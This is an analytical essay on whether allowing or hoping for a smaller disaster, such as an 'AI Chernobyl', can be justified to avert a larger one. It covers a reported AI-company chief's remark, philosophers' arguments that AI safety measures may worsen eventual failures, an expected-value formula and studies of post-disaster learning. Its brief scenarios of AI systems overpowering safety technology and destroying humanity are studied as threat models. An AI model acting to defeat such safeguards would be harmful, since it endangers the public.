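# The ethics of allowing or hoping for a smaller disaster that might avert a larger one

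## What is being judged: causing, allowing, welcoming and hoping

An instructive disaster is a harmful event that might lead people to prevent a larger one they fear. The idea that such an event could be worth the harm to its victims predates current worries about artificial intelligence. In a 1945 letter, the physicist Edward Teller wrote that using the atomic bomb in combat might be the best way to convince everybody that the next war would be fatal. The ethical question is what someone who holds such a belief may do, and what they may want to happen.

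### A remark at second hand

A current version comes from the head of a leading AI company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has repeated it in several interviews without naming the man. In The Diary Of A CEO's podcast interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Russell says the man sees two possible futures. In one, an AI disaster about as bad as Chernobyl, the 1986 explosion at a nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, frightens governments into regulating the industry. In the other, governments do nothing and people eventually lose control of AI. "He's talked to the governments and they won't do it," Russell says, so the man considered the Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case.

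The man's reason for not stopping is competition. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes Russell as saying that the companies are in an arms race, that none of them can pull out alone, and that only governments could end the race for all of them. A chief executive who tried to slow down would be replaced by someone willing to keep going.

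This is second-hand testimony about an anonymous speaker ("I won't say which one", Russell told Whitworth), so nobody can ask him what he meant or whether he has acted on it. The wording also varies between reports. In Whitworth's account, Russell attributes to him the phrase "the best we can hope for", while in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, a report from a summit in New Delhi, Russell speaks of "the best case". "The best we can hope for" usually means the least bad of a few bad outcomes, and people say it of outcomes they dread. The remark is therefore good evidence that one powerful person ranks a limited disaster above an unlimited one, but poor evidence that he wants either.

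Someone who accepts a "small" or "Chernobyl-scale" disaster may be accepting much more harm than they realize. Russell's own examples, as Whitworth gives them, include a trading attack that sets off a global recession and a small engineered pandemic, and he thinks each could kill thousands or millions of people. His reported figures for Chernobyl also differ. In one interview he puts its indirect deaths at perhaps tens of thousands, while Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, reports him giving a figure of around four thousand.

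Russell accepts the forecast and told The Diary Of A CEO that he sees the same two possibilities. But he argues that governments should act before a disaster happens, an option the company head has given up on. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling governments' failure to act "a total dereliction of duty". In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he asks for safety conditions that every system must meet before release, "a barrier across the track".

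Others have taken quite different attitudes to the same imagined event. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, expects an attack on energy or financial systems within a year or so. Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "may be enough to make people really pay attention". Hinton predicts that the attack may have this benefit, but he does not say he would like it to happen. Tangermann's *Blast Radius*, which draws on reporting by *The Economist*, describes AI executives who dread a Chernobyl-style event because it would turn the public against their products.

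Gilman goes further than his evidence when he concludes from Russell's story of one chief executive that "the industry's own leadership" has made peace with needing a disaster. He describes that leadership first as hoping that the disaster "turns out to be containable rather than terminal" and then, within a few lines, as "hoping for a survivable catastrophe". Almost anyone would hope that a disaster, if one must come, stays within bounds, but that is different from hoping for the disaster to happen. Gardels's essay on the same podcast conversation, *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, ends with a third hope, that a disaster is not the only thing that can save us. A person can hold that hope while fully agreeing with the company head's ranking.

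### The regulator case

An invented case with fixed facts is better to judge than the company head's remark, because too much about him is unknown.

An official runs an agency that licenses plants using a hazardous technology. Her inspectors have found a gap in the safety rules, which don't require automatic shut-offs at older plants but should. She can close the gap with a single order, at modest cost to the operators. Her engineers estimate that if she doesn't, there is about a one in two chance of a serious accident over the next five years, and that such an accident would kill about a hundred workers and neighbours.

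She is also afraid of something far worse. Companies have begun to build a new type of plant that her agency has no power over, and a failure at one of those could kill three hundred thousand people. She has asked the legislature for stronger rules three times, and it has refused each time. She believes that an accident at one of the old plants would change enough votes, so she is considering not signing the order.

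Closing the gap would protect the hundred but would not directly reduce the larger danger. The workers and neighbours don't know about the gap, and nobody has asked them what risks they would accept for better laws. Some of them also live close enough to the new plants to be threatened by the larger disaster. Her job is to protect them. She takes no pleasure in the idea, and if the legislature passed her rules tomorrow, she would sign the order the same afternoon.

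She may also be wrong about the votes. Legislators might conclude that old plants are the problem and speed up the new ones as the modern, safe alternative. A response like this, which makes the larger disaster more likely, is a backfire.

### What people run together

"Letting it happen" and "hoping for it" are loose descriptions that together cover at least seven different things. Small changes to the regulator case show how these things differ.

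The official could cause the accident, say by ordering a test that she knows an old plant will fail. Hardly anybody in the debate about instructive disasters proposes this, but people judge the other options by comparison with it. She could instead remove a safeguard, for example by repealing the shut-off rule if it already existed. An accident would still require an operator's mistake, but the rule had protected the workers from that mistake until she repealed it.

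In the case as first described, she declines to add a safeguard that was already missing when she took office. If she had no power to issue the order but still had the inspectors' report, keeping it to herself would be withholding a warning. Many people who hold no office could do the same, such as an engineer who finds a fault in somebody else's plant. Withholding a warning also differs from declining to add a safeguard because the people at risk might have protected themselves if she had spoken.

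All four kinds of conduct raise the chance that people die, compared with what she could have done instead, but hoping by itself does not. She could sign the order, do everything her job requires, and still go home privately wishing that an old plant would blow up. A citizen with no influence over any plant could wish the same.

Being glad afterwards differs from hoping because the event has already happened. If an accident occurs despite the shut-offs and the legislature then passes the rules, the official may be glad of the rules but grieve over the deaths, or she may be glad, all things considered, that events went as they did. People who report being glad often do not say which they mean.

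Last, she can make use of a disaster that nobody wanted. On the morning after the accident, she takes the findings to the legislature and asks for a fourth vote. Her decision to go has no effect on who died. People use "welcoming" a disaster to mean both this and being glad it happened, but a person can work hard to get laws passed after an accident while deeply wishing it had never occurred.

According to Russell's account, the company head only made a forecast and ranked two bad outcomes, and neither of those is one of the seven. His position is still less comfortable than a commentator's, because if the disaster came from his own company's system, he would have helped cause it, whatever he had felt beforehand.

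Sorting cases by what people do leaves out why they do it. Two officials can leave the same shut-off order unsigned, one because she thinks shut-offs cost too much and the other because she is counting on the accident. They would look the same to an observer, and whether they differ morally depends on ideas that need defining first.

### Terms

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If leaving the gap open carries an even chance of a hundred deaths, the expected toll is fifty deaths. The possible benefit is the accident's warning value, meaning how much people's response to the accident reduces the chance or size of the larger disaster. If that response backfires and makes the larger disaster more likely or worse, the warning value is negative.

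The distinction between doing and allowing separates bringing harm about from failing to prevent it. A man who pushes a child into a pond does harm, while one who walks past a drowning child allows it. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm, though they don't conclude that allowing it is all right. Removing a safeguard has features of both, so it needs separate treatment.

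A person intends a harm if she aims at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. She merely foresees it if she expects it as a side effect that her plan doesn't need. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill people next door, merely foresees their deaths. A pilot who bombs their homes to end the war through terror intends them. According to the doctrine of double effect, an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is only foreseen.

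Using a person as a means here is pursuing a goal through what happens to that person, without their consent. For example, a general might leave a town undefended because news of a massacre will bring his allies into the war. He doesn't attack the townspeople himself, but his plan depends on their being massacred. Using people as a means overlaps with intending harm but isn't the same, since one can use people without wanting them to be harmed.

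Judging a policy ex ante means judging it by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Someone who lives near an old plant and might also die in the larger disaster could have better or worse overall prospects if the gap stays open. The question looks different after the accident, when the victims are known.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody could put things right afterwards, so any lesson has to come from a smaller event. People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for an event that falls short of an irreversible catastrophe and makes the danger plain to those who could act. A warning shot need not kill anyone, whereas an instructive disaster always has victims, so writers who use the two terms interchangeably overlook the less harmful kind of warning. Political scientists use the broader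 term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the public agenda, though that does not guarantee a good law.

### The questions, and how far each answer reaches

Someone who has to judge the official, or who is the official, needs answers to these questions:

1. Do the expected benefits of the smaller disaster exceed its deaths?
2. Would the people with the power to act learn the right lesson from it?
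3. Would she be causing the harm or only allowing it?
4. If she lets the accident happen for the sake of its effect on the legislature, is she using the victims as a means?
5. Is the decision hers to make, and could the people at risk agree to it?
6. Whatever she may do, what may she hope for?
7. Could she get the warning without the victims?

The questions about benefit and learning come first because every defence of an instructive disaster depends on them. Suppose the legislature would ignore the accident, or would blame the old plants and speed up the new ones. Then leaving the order unsigned risks a hundred deaths for no benefit, so the official must sign it. The same finding rules out causing the accident, repealing the rule and hiding the report, since the same benefit was supposed to justify each of them. But if an accident happens despite her best efforts to prevent it, even a slim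 chance of a better law is still reason enough to ask for one.

Other answers apply to fewer cases. If the decision is not hers to make, she must not leave the gap open for this reason, even if her calculations are right. That would not settle whether her private wishes are wrong, since nobody needs authority to hope. If she would not be causing the harm, that answers one charge against her, but she could still be accused of neglecting people in her care. And someone could conclude that she wrongs the workers by counting on their deaths, yet see no wrong in a colleague who tried to stop the accident, failed, and was glad of the new law.

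If a drill or a published account of a near miss would be just as likely to persuade the legislature to act, then leaving the workers exposed is unjustified, even if the answers to all the other questions favour it.

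## Whether the expected benefit exceeds the harm

If the official leaves the shut-off order unsigned, she risks a hundred lives in the hope of changing a vote. Whether that risk has a positive expected value depends on several quantities that she can only guess. Two papers by philosophers come close to giving her a defence. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that making AI safer could make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, argue that AI accidents could help to bring about a ban on dangerous research. These arguments are distinct, because only the second depends on people learning from an accident.

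### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but if she falls from much higher, she may die, so giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

They suggest that AI safety work may resemble the chalk. If an AI system keeps growing more powerful and is bound to fail at some point, then a safety measure that postpones the first failure also makes it more destructive. They don't need every later failure to be worse. There may be spikes and pillows on the ground, so that a long fall sometimes hurts less than a short one, as long as longer falls are worse on average. The argument has four premises:

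1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. For AI, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. **Common decency.** If someone expects an action to make things go worse, they shouldn't do it.

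It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle because the argument looks sound but has a highly implausible conclusion, and they find it harder to refute than they expected. They say it gives no reason to stop sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because sterilising instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time and locking a door doesn't help to produce more powerful burglars. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety, because one nuclear accident might set off others.

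The early fall in the climber's story is better only because it is shorter. It would be better even if the climber and everyone watching forgot about it the next day. The argument therefore doesn't rely on the early failure serving as a warning, so it doesn't support the company head's forecast about frightened governments.

One objection in favour of safety measures is that if they make the first failure more serious, they may also make it more instructive. A climber who has a trivial fall may learn nothing from it, whereas one who breaks an ankle has to rethink how she climbs. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb end worse, they will make each later climb end worse too. They add that fallible people and organisations would have to apply the lessons, probably too slowly to keep up with AI, and that every further incident is another chance of catastrophe. They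 call the hope that one terrible failure would end all climbing for good somewhat naive, but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

### How well the premises hold up

Possible replies to the argument include optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that a failure is certain. To answer the argument, they have to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Evidence that safety measures reduce the number of disasters is not enough, because fewer disasters means a longer wait for the next one, and AI will be more powerful by then.

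Cappelen and colleagues think safeguards are unlikely to keep preventing disaster. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power. Near-perfect safety is also far harder to achieve than fairly good safety, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety and danger stay level on average, one period in which danger exceeds safety could be enough for a disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises a related worry by examining whether safety techniques share the same weaknesses. Developers who rely on several imperfect techniques hope that each will catch what the others miss, but techniques with a common weakness can all fail together.

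These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that a catastrophic one is certain. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the paper on bans hasn't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that they meant only to lower the estimated probability that attempts to give AI acceptable goals will succeed, not to prove that those attempts will fail. The sample calculations in *AI Survival Stories* put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 0.01 and 66 per cent, depending on how much confidence one has in four possible ways of surviving.

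The climb argument can hold despite this uncertainty because it sets a low threshold for failure. An AI accident that kills 10,000 people is quite likely over a long enough period. But the lower the threshold, the more the argument depends on its second premise, that a later first failure would be much worse.

Mitigators dispute that second premise. They accept that the climber will fall, but propose to put a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people would have to maintain the net, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but smoothing them out would take extraordinarily fine control, and deaths can't be undone at all. They also warn that mitigation may delay some failures until AI is more powerful.

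They concede that a safeguard can make a failure milder as well as less likely. Handles bolted to the rock make a fall less likely, and they also give a falling climber something to grab. She'd get higher with them than without them, but she might still be better off. Many ordinary safeguards work in both ways. An automatic shut-off, for example, can stop a fault from becoming an accident, and it can cut short an accident that has already begun. Their argument applies only to safeguards that postpone a failure without making it any milder, and they don't show how much of AI safety work is of that kind.

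The third premise, that safety work lets AI become more powerful before it first fails, has some support. In *Automation and its Discontents*, a reply to the paper on bans, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) note that training models on human feedback has arguably been crucial to making them useful and commercially successful. But they point out that preventing minor accidents can teach engineers how to prevent catastrophic ones. If that's right, engineers can learn this from safety work without an accident happening first.

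Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they deny that we should judge the measures by that failure. Some appeal to learning, as above. Others think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final disaster, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a dangerous gamble. The most damaging form of holism uses Cappelen and colleagues' own example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. A bystander can save only the village. If she does, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so she should clearly save it.

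The terrorist's case is a counterexample to the second premise. Carefully stated, that premise is that the larger an option's expected first failure, the worse things go overall. In the terrorist's case, the reverse is true.

Cappelen and colleagues respond that nobody can be so certain about AI. A superintelligent system might ignore people, much as people ignore ants, so the final disaster may never come. The destruction of the village might also lead the town to take precautions. And because a technology that looks safe attracts funding, preventing the smaller accidents could bring the final one sooner. The argument about funding is serious and doesn't depend on people learning from accidents. But the argument about precautions, which does depend on learning, is in tension with their earlier pessimism. If people and organisations are too slow to learn enough from a serious failure, it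 is hard to see why they would learn enough from a mild one.

The regulator case has the same structure as the terrorist example. If the official signs the order, the first serious accident is more likely to happen at a new plant than at an old one, and it would be far deadlier there. That is a reason not to sign only if an accident at an old plant would change what happens at the new ones.

### Stopping the climb

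The story offers only a choice between chalk and no chalk, but someone standing below the climber could also tell her to come down. Similarly, many people who fear AI want companies to pause or stop developing it. Doing so would not help AI become more powerful before it fails, so the argument doesn't apply to their proposal. At the end of the paper, Cappelen and colleagues include bans on certain kinds of research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument, and they say the option of not building very powerful systems is worth exploring.

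The usual answer is that companies and governments won't stop advancing AI because they would have to give up too much. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* uses the term "safety tax" for what developers give up by proceeding safely, and gives the example of a rule that allows only "2010-level AI". AI from 2010 was safe enough, but the benefits of going further are so large that many developers would refuse to follow the rule. They would give up less by halting at today's level, since people could keep the systems they already have, though each company would still be tempted to overtake the rest.

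The difficulty of stopping is a problem for the climb argument too. An injured climber can't carry on, so an early fall spares her a later and deadlier one. But an AI failure that kills 10,000 people doesn't by itself prevent anyone from building the next system. If people can stop without a disaster, they should stop now. If even a disaster wouldn't make them stop, an early failure doesn't prevent the later ones, just as the attack on the village doesn't prevent the attacks on the town and the city. An early failure would help only if it got people to stop who otherwise wouldn't have, or did enough physical damage to hold the industry back. The first possibility depends on the failure's value as a warning, which the climb argument was supposed to do without.

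### Using accidents to win a ban

The second paper, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes that claim directly. One of the ways it describes for humanity to survive advanced AI is a "cultural plateau", a lasting ban on research that would make AI extremely powerful. Such a ban is difficult because people disagree about whether the danger is real, the rewards of continuing are great, and nobody wants to stop alone. An accident could reduce the disagreement by convincing people that AI is dangerous. It could also reduce the rivalry by making one particular ban, such as a ban on the capability that caused the accident, the obvious one to agree on.

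People who think a smaller AI accident could avert a larger disaster expect this only if the accident is large enough to alarm people, is clearly caused by AI, and has no easy fix that would let developers carry on as before. A near miss might also be enough.

The paper's fourth section argues for changing the priorities of AI safety. In an example called the Crucial Scenario, developers in 2030 build a system that could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI from becoming more powerful. By 2040, a system can get past the old safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed in 2030, people might have banned the research in time.

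Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden drawback, because it may lower the chance of a ban. They deny that this is a reason to let any given accident happen. Preventing one accident may make almost no difference to the chance of a ban, and it saves the people the accident would have harmed. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident or near accident, if it occurs, results in a ban. This makes use of a disaster, as the official does by going back to the legislature the morning after.

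They also compare requiring AI companies to get a licence before releasing a system with letting them release it freely but making them pay for any damage afterwards. They write that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer the second approach, which they describe as less likely to prevent accidents. They want safety researchers to look for alternatives to accident prevention too. If money and effort followed that advice, developers would presumably prevent fewer accidents.

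Sterri and Skjelbred read Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's proposal as a plan to allow accidents and then exploit them. They doubt that it is permissible to significantly raise the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary, and they complain that the paper gives no argument that it is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. In a footnote they add that it doesn't support allowing them either, "even if it raises the probability of accidents". Everybody allows accidents in the trivial sense that nobody does everything possible to prevent them. In the morally important sense, they say, allowing an accident typically involves someone who is ordinarily expected to help and who knows she could have prevented it.

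So the paper recommends exploiting accidents but not letting a particular one happen, though it does give a reason to choose laws under which more of them will happen. The official can't use it to excuse leaving the order unsigned. She has a duty to protect the workers and knows about the gap, so by the paper's own definition she would be allowing the accident. A legislator who voted against licensing because it would prevent too many accidents could cite the paper more fairly. She wouldn't know which accident her vote would fail to prevent or who would die in it. Whether that makes her conduct any better is a question about doing and allowing rather than about expected value.

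### The break-even formula

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the cost of preventing accidents is hard to estimate. It depends on how likely an accident is to produce a ban, how much a ban would improve our chances, and how much harm the accident would do. With two further terms for what could go wrong, these considerations fit into a short formula:

**net lives saved = qΔL − bkL − eL − S**

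- S is the number of deaths in the smaller disaster.
- L is the number of deaths in the larger one.
- q is the chance that the smaller disaster leads to effective reform.
- Δ is the amount by which reform lowers the probability of the larger disaster.
- b is the chance of a backfire.
- k is the amount by which a backfire raises the probability of the larger disaster.
- e is the added chance that the smaller disaster itself grows into the larger one.

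The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose the smaller disaster would kill 5,000 people and the larger one 10 million. The smaller disaster has a 20 per cent chance of leading to effective reform, which would lower the probability of the larger one by five percentage points (Δ = 0.05). It has a 30 per cent chance of backfiring, which would raise that probability by two percentage points (k = 0.02). In the remaining half of cases, little changes. There is also a 0.2 per cent chance that the smaller disaster becomes the larger one (e = 0.002). The table compares this case with one in which the chance of reform is 15 per cent.

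| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved through reform (qΔL) | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Lives lost through backfire (bkL) | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Lives lost through escalation (eL) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths in the smaller disaster (S) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Net lives saved** | **+15,000** | **−10,000** |

The losses add up to 85,000 lives in both columns. Each percentage point of q adds 5,000 lives to the expected benefit, so the benefit equals the losses when q is 0.17. Two forecasters who put q at 20 and 15 per cent would normally think they more or less agreed, but here they disagree about whether the smaller disaster would save more lives than it took.

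The other estimates matter just as much. With q back at 0.2, the benefit disappears if the chance of backfire is 37.5 per cent instead of 30, or if the chance of escalation is 3.5 in a thousand instead of two. The death toll of the smaller disaster would have to rise from 5,000 to 20,000 to have the same effect. People who ask whether a disaster would be "worth it" tend to compare the deaths in the two disasters, but in this example the death toll of the smaller one is the least important of the four terms.

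For the official, S is about 100 and L is 300,000. An accident at an old plant can't spread to the new ones, so e is zero. If the other invented numbers stay the same, an accident would on average save 3,000 lives through reform, lose 1,800 through backfire and kill 100 people directly, for a net gain of 1,100 lives. Because there is only an even chance of an accident, her expected gain from leaving the gap open is half of that, or 550 lives. The gain turns into a loss if the chance of reform is below about 13 per cent. She has already misjudged her legislature three times, and she would have to know it very well to be sure that the chance is higher than that.

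Several mistakes would make the net benefit look larger than it is. She must count only how much the accident raises the chance of reform. If the legislature has a 10 per cent chance of passing the rules anyway and a 20 per cent chance after an accident, then q is 0.1. The fall in risk also can't be larger than the original risk. If the larger disaster had only a 3 per cent chance of happening, no reform could lower it by five points. She also has to compare leaving the gap open with the best alternative, such as a drill. The formula counts only deaths in the two disasters, so it leaves out injuries, grief and whatever good a banned technology might have done.

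The estimates also depend on one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that small AI accidents are likely but probably wouldn't lead to a ban, while very large ones might lead to a ban but are less likely. The largest could destroy the humanity that the ban was meant to save. Assuming a more severe smaller disaster therefore raises q, but it also raises S and probably e.

Sterri and Skjelbred note that it is hard to use an accident to make a convincing political case if one has done nothing to prevent it. If reporters discovered that the official knew about the gap and left it open, the public would probably blame her, and the legislators who had refused to regulate the new plants would have a good excuse to keep refusing. Her conduct would then have lowered q and perhaps raised b.

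A disaster can also make later disasters more likely even if nobody draws any lesson from it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. His leading example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive but would damage trust between countries and encourage them to develop more dangerous weapons. The value of e therefore has to account for every way the smaller disaster weakens the world's defences, as well as cases in which the disaster itself spreads.

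Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger at rapid job losses from AI to win a ban than wait for accidents to prompt one. But they concede that mass unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, strengthen authoritarian movements that make international agreement harder, and raise tensions that could lead to nuclear war or engineered pandemics. They still think the strategy is worth pursuing, but they don't estimate whether the chance of a ban is large enough to justify those risks.

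### When the stakes include the whole future

The terms of the formula can be regrouped:

**net lives saved = L(qΔ − bk − e) − S**

The part in brackets is the net fall in the probability of the larger disaster. With the first set of invented numbers, it is 0.01 − 0.006 − 0.002 = 0.002. If the larger disaster would kill 10 million people, this reduction saves 20,000 lives in expectation, so the expected benefit exceeds the harm only if the smaller disaster kills fewer than 20,000 people. If the larger disaster would kill all eight billion people now alive, the same reduction saves 16 million lives in expectation.

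Some philosophers would also count the people who would never be born. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom gave a low estimate of 10^16 future lives, or ten thousand trillion. Multiplying 0.002 by that number gives 20 trillion lives. S then has no practical effect on the answer, since even a smaller disaster that killed half of humanity would subtract only four billion. The answer depends only on whether qΔ − bk − e is positive or negative.

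Critics of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, find this alarming. Peter Singer, although a utilitarian, warned in 2021 that a focus on human extinction can make present suffering look negligible and seem to justify almost anything that improves our chances of survival. The expected benefit is also hard to check. If 10^16 lives are at stake, a net fall in risk of one in a billion is worth ten million lives, but nobody can measure a change that small or tell it apart from an equally small rise. Someone who already wants to let a disaster happen can therefore easily justify it with a number that nobody can disprove.

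Longtermists can reply that large stakes multiply losses as well as gains, so they don't by themselves favour the smaller disaster. If the chance of reform is 15 per cent instead of 20, the part in brackets becomes −0.0005, and with the same 10^16 lives at stake, the smaller disaster brings an expected loss of five trillion lives. Ord's risk factors suggest that many disasters would leave humanity more exposed to extinction, in which case someone who cares only about the distant future should be especially keen to prevent them.

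Ignoring future generations wouldn't remove the problem either. With eight billion present lives at stake, the same small fall in risk outweighs millions of deaths. If we only add up lives, a big enough disaster always makes the deaths in a smaller one negligible, so the complaint applies to that way of reasoning in general. Some philosophers respond that very small probabilities shouldn't decide what we do, however large the stakes. That would exclude the one-in-a-billion case, but it might not exclude a change of two in a thousand, which is about the size of risk that safety regulators deal with every day.

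William MacAskill, one of the founders of longtermism, gives a different reply in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that calculations in favour of doing harm for good consequences are almost never right in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would produce the best outcome. This protects the victims better than the reply about risk factors, which would support sacrificing them if good evidence showed that a certain kind of disaster made extinction less likely. But a rule against doing harm may not cover the official, who would say that she is only failing to prevent it.

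## Whether past disasters taught their lessons

The official gains by leaving the gap open only if an accident has more than about a 13 per cent chance of leading to the new rules. No source gives the actual chance, but political scientists have studied what legislatures do after disasters, and management researchers have measured whether mines, airlines and rocket builders have fewer accidents after a bad one. Their results give her some reason for hope, but only under conditions she would have to check.

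### What legislatures do

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the main theory of focusing events. These events are sudden and fairly rare, they harm a particular place or group, and the public learns of them at about the same time as the government. The timing matters because officials and companies usually know about a problem first and can describe it in a way that calls for no action. After a sudden disaster, they have to compete with everyone else to explain what went wrong.

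Organised groups largely decide what happens after a disaster. Those that want change present the disaster as proof that existing policy has failed, while those content with it call the disaster a freak event or blame one careless operator. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that groups often try to widen or contain the argument afterwards. His theory builds on John Kingdon's account of law-making, in which a law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. A disaster supplies the problem but not the proposal, and public attention soon moves on, so people who already have a proposal have a great advantage.

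Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. American earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and knew what they wanted. After large earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and near Los Angeles in 1971, they won a national programme in 1977 to reduce earthquake hazards. No comparable group lobbied about hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief money. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and environmental groups were ready to press for a law. The Oil Pollution Act passed the following year. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 drew enormous attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already settled on their positions. Each side used the accident to repeat its case, and Congress passed no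 comparable law.

Even when a law passes, it may not show that anyone has understood the disaster. In his later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland looks at whether officials changed what they did, and his account of natural hazards is discouraging. Specialists agree that governments should spend money before a disaster, on measures such as building codes and keeping houses out of flood plains. One study he cites put the benefit at four dollars for every dollar spent. But politicians gain more from handing out relief quickly. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main federal programme for reducing future damage came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief, and communities could get money from the programme only after a disaster.

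Some responses to past disasters increased the danger from future ones. Congress set up a national flood insurance programme in 1968 and required towns that joined it to adopt building standards. But it kept premiums artificially low, which subsidised building in places likely to flood and helped to put more people at risk.

A new disaster can also undo what people learned from an old one. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for natural hazards. When an earthquake shook Seattle in early 2001 and did little damage, supporters gave the project much of the credit, but the Bush administration ended it that year. After the September 11 attacks, the government moved FEMA into a new department focused mainly on terrorism. Birkland argues that by the time of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the agency was less able to deal with natural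 hazards than it had been in the 1990s.

Legislators may also act before they know the cause. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, many assumed a bomb had destroyed it, and Congress passed new airport security measures within months. Investigators later concluded fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. Official inquiries ought to prevent such mistakes, but a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network argues that few post-disaster reports contain much real learning. Officials often write them in a hurry to "do something" and fill them largely with political rhetoric.

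### Whether organisations have fewer accidents afterwards

A disaster can also make the people who run dangerous equipment more careful, whatever legislators do. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, tested this with data on fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to a summary from BYU, his university, the data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85 per cent for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen suspected that this was because people who remembered the accident soon left, as staff turnover was 37 per cent a year.

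The 85 per cent reduction is weak support for instructive disasters because the risk was already small. An average mine had a fatal accident about once every 250 years. If the effect fades steadily between the second year and the fifth, one fatal accident at an average mine prevents about 0.012 later ones there, so it would take more than 80 fatal accidents to prevent one. Mines that have accidents are probably more dangerous than average, which improves the ratio, but they would have to be more than 80 times as dangerous for each accident to prevent one later accident at the same mine.

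The effect on other mines matters more to whether an accident saves lives overall. Madsen found that a fatal accident lowered the chance of another at any American mine by about 2.5 to 3 per cent. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so this would mean roughly one fewer each year, and the effect seems to have lasted for several years. If this estimate is right, an accident might prevent more deaths than it caused.

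This result supports the official's argument more than any other in these studies, but she shouldn't rely on it. An effect of a few per cent is easy to confuse with the effects of other changes in the industry. If each of the 39 accidents lowered the risk everywhere by 3 per cent, a year without any would leave mining about three times as dangerous, which is hard to believe. Madsen also couldn't establish why mines became safer. He thought that deaths reminded miners to follow procedures they already had, and that later regulation helped.

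*Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that Madsen and Vinit Desai then reviewed more than 4,600 orbital rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that hadn't. The researchers estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent from successes. If they kept losing the lessons from failures at the same rate, they would still have more than half after five years, by which time the coal mines had lost all of theirs. One likely reason is that launch organisations investigated their failures and wrote down the causes, so the lessons remained when staff left.

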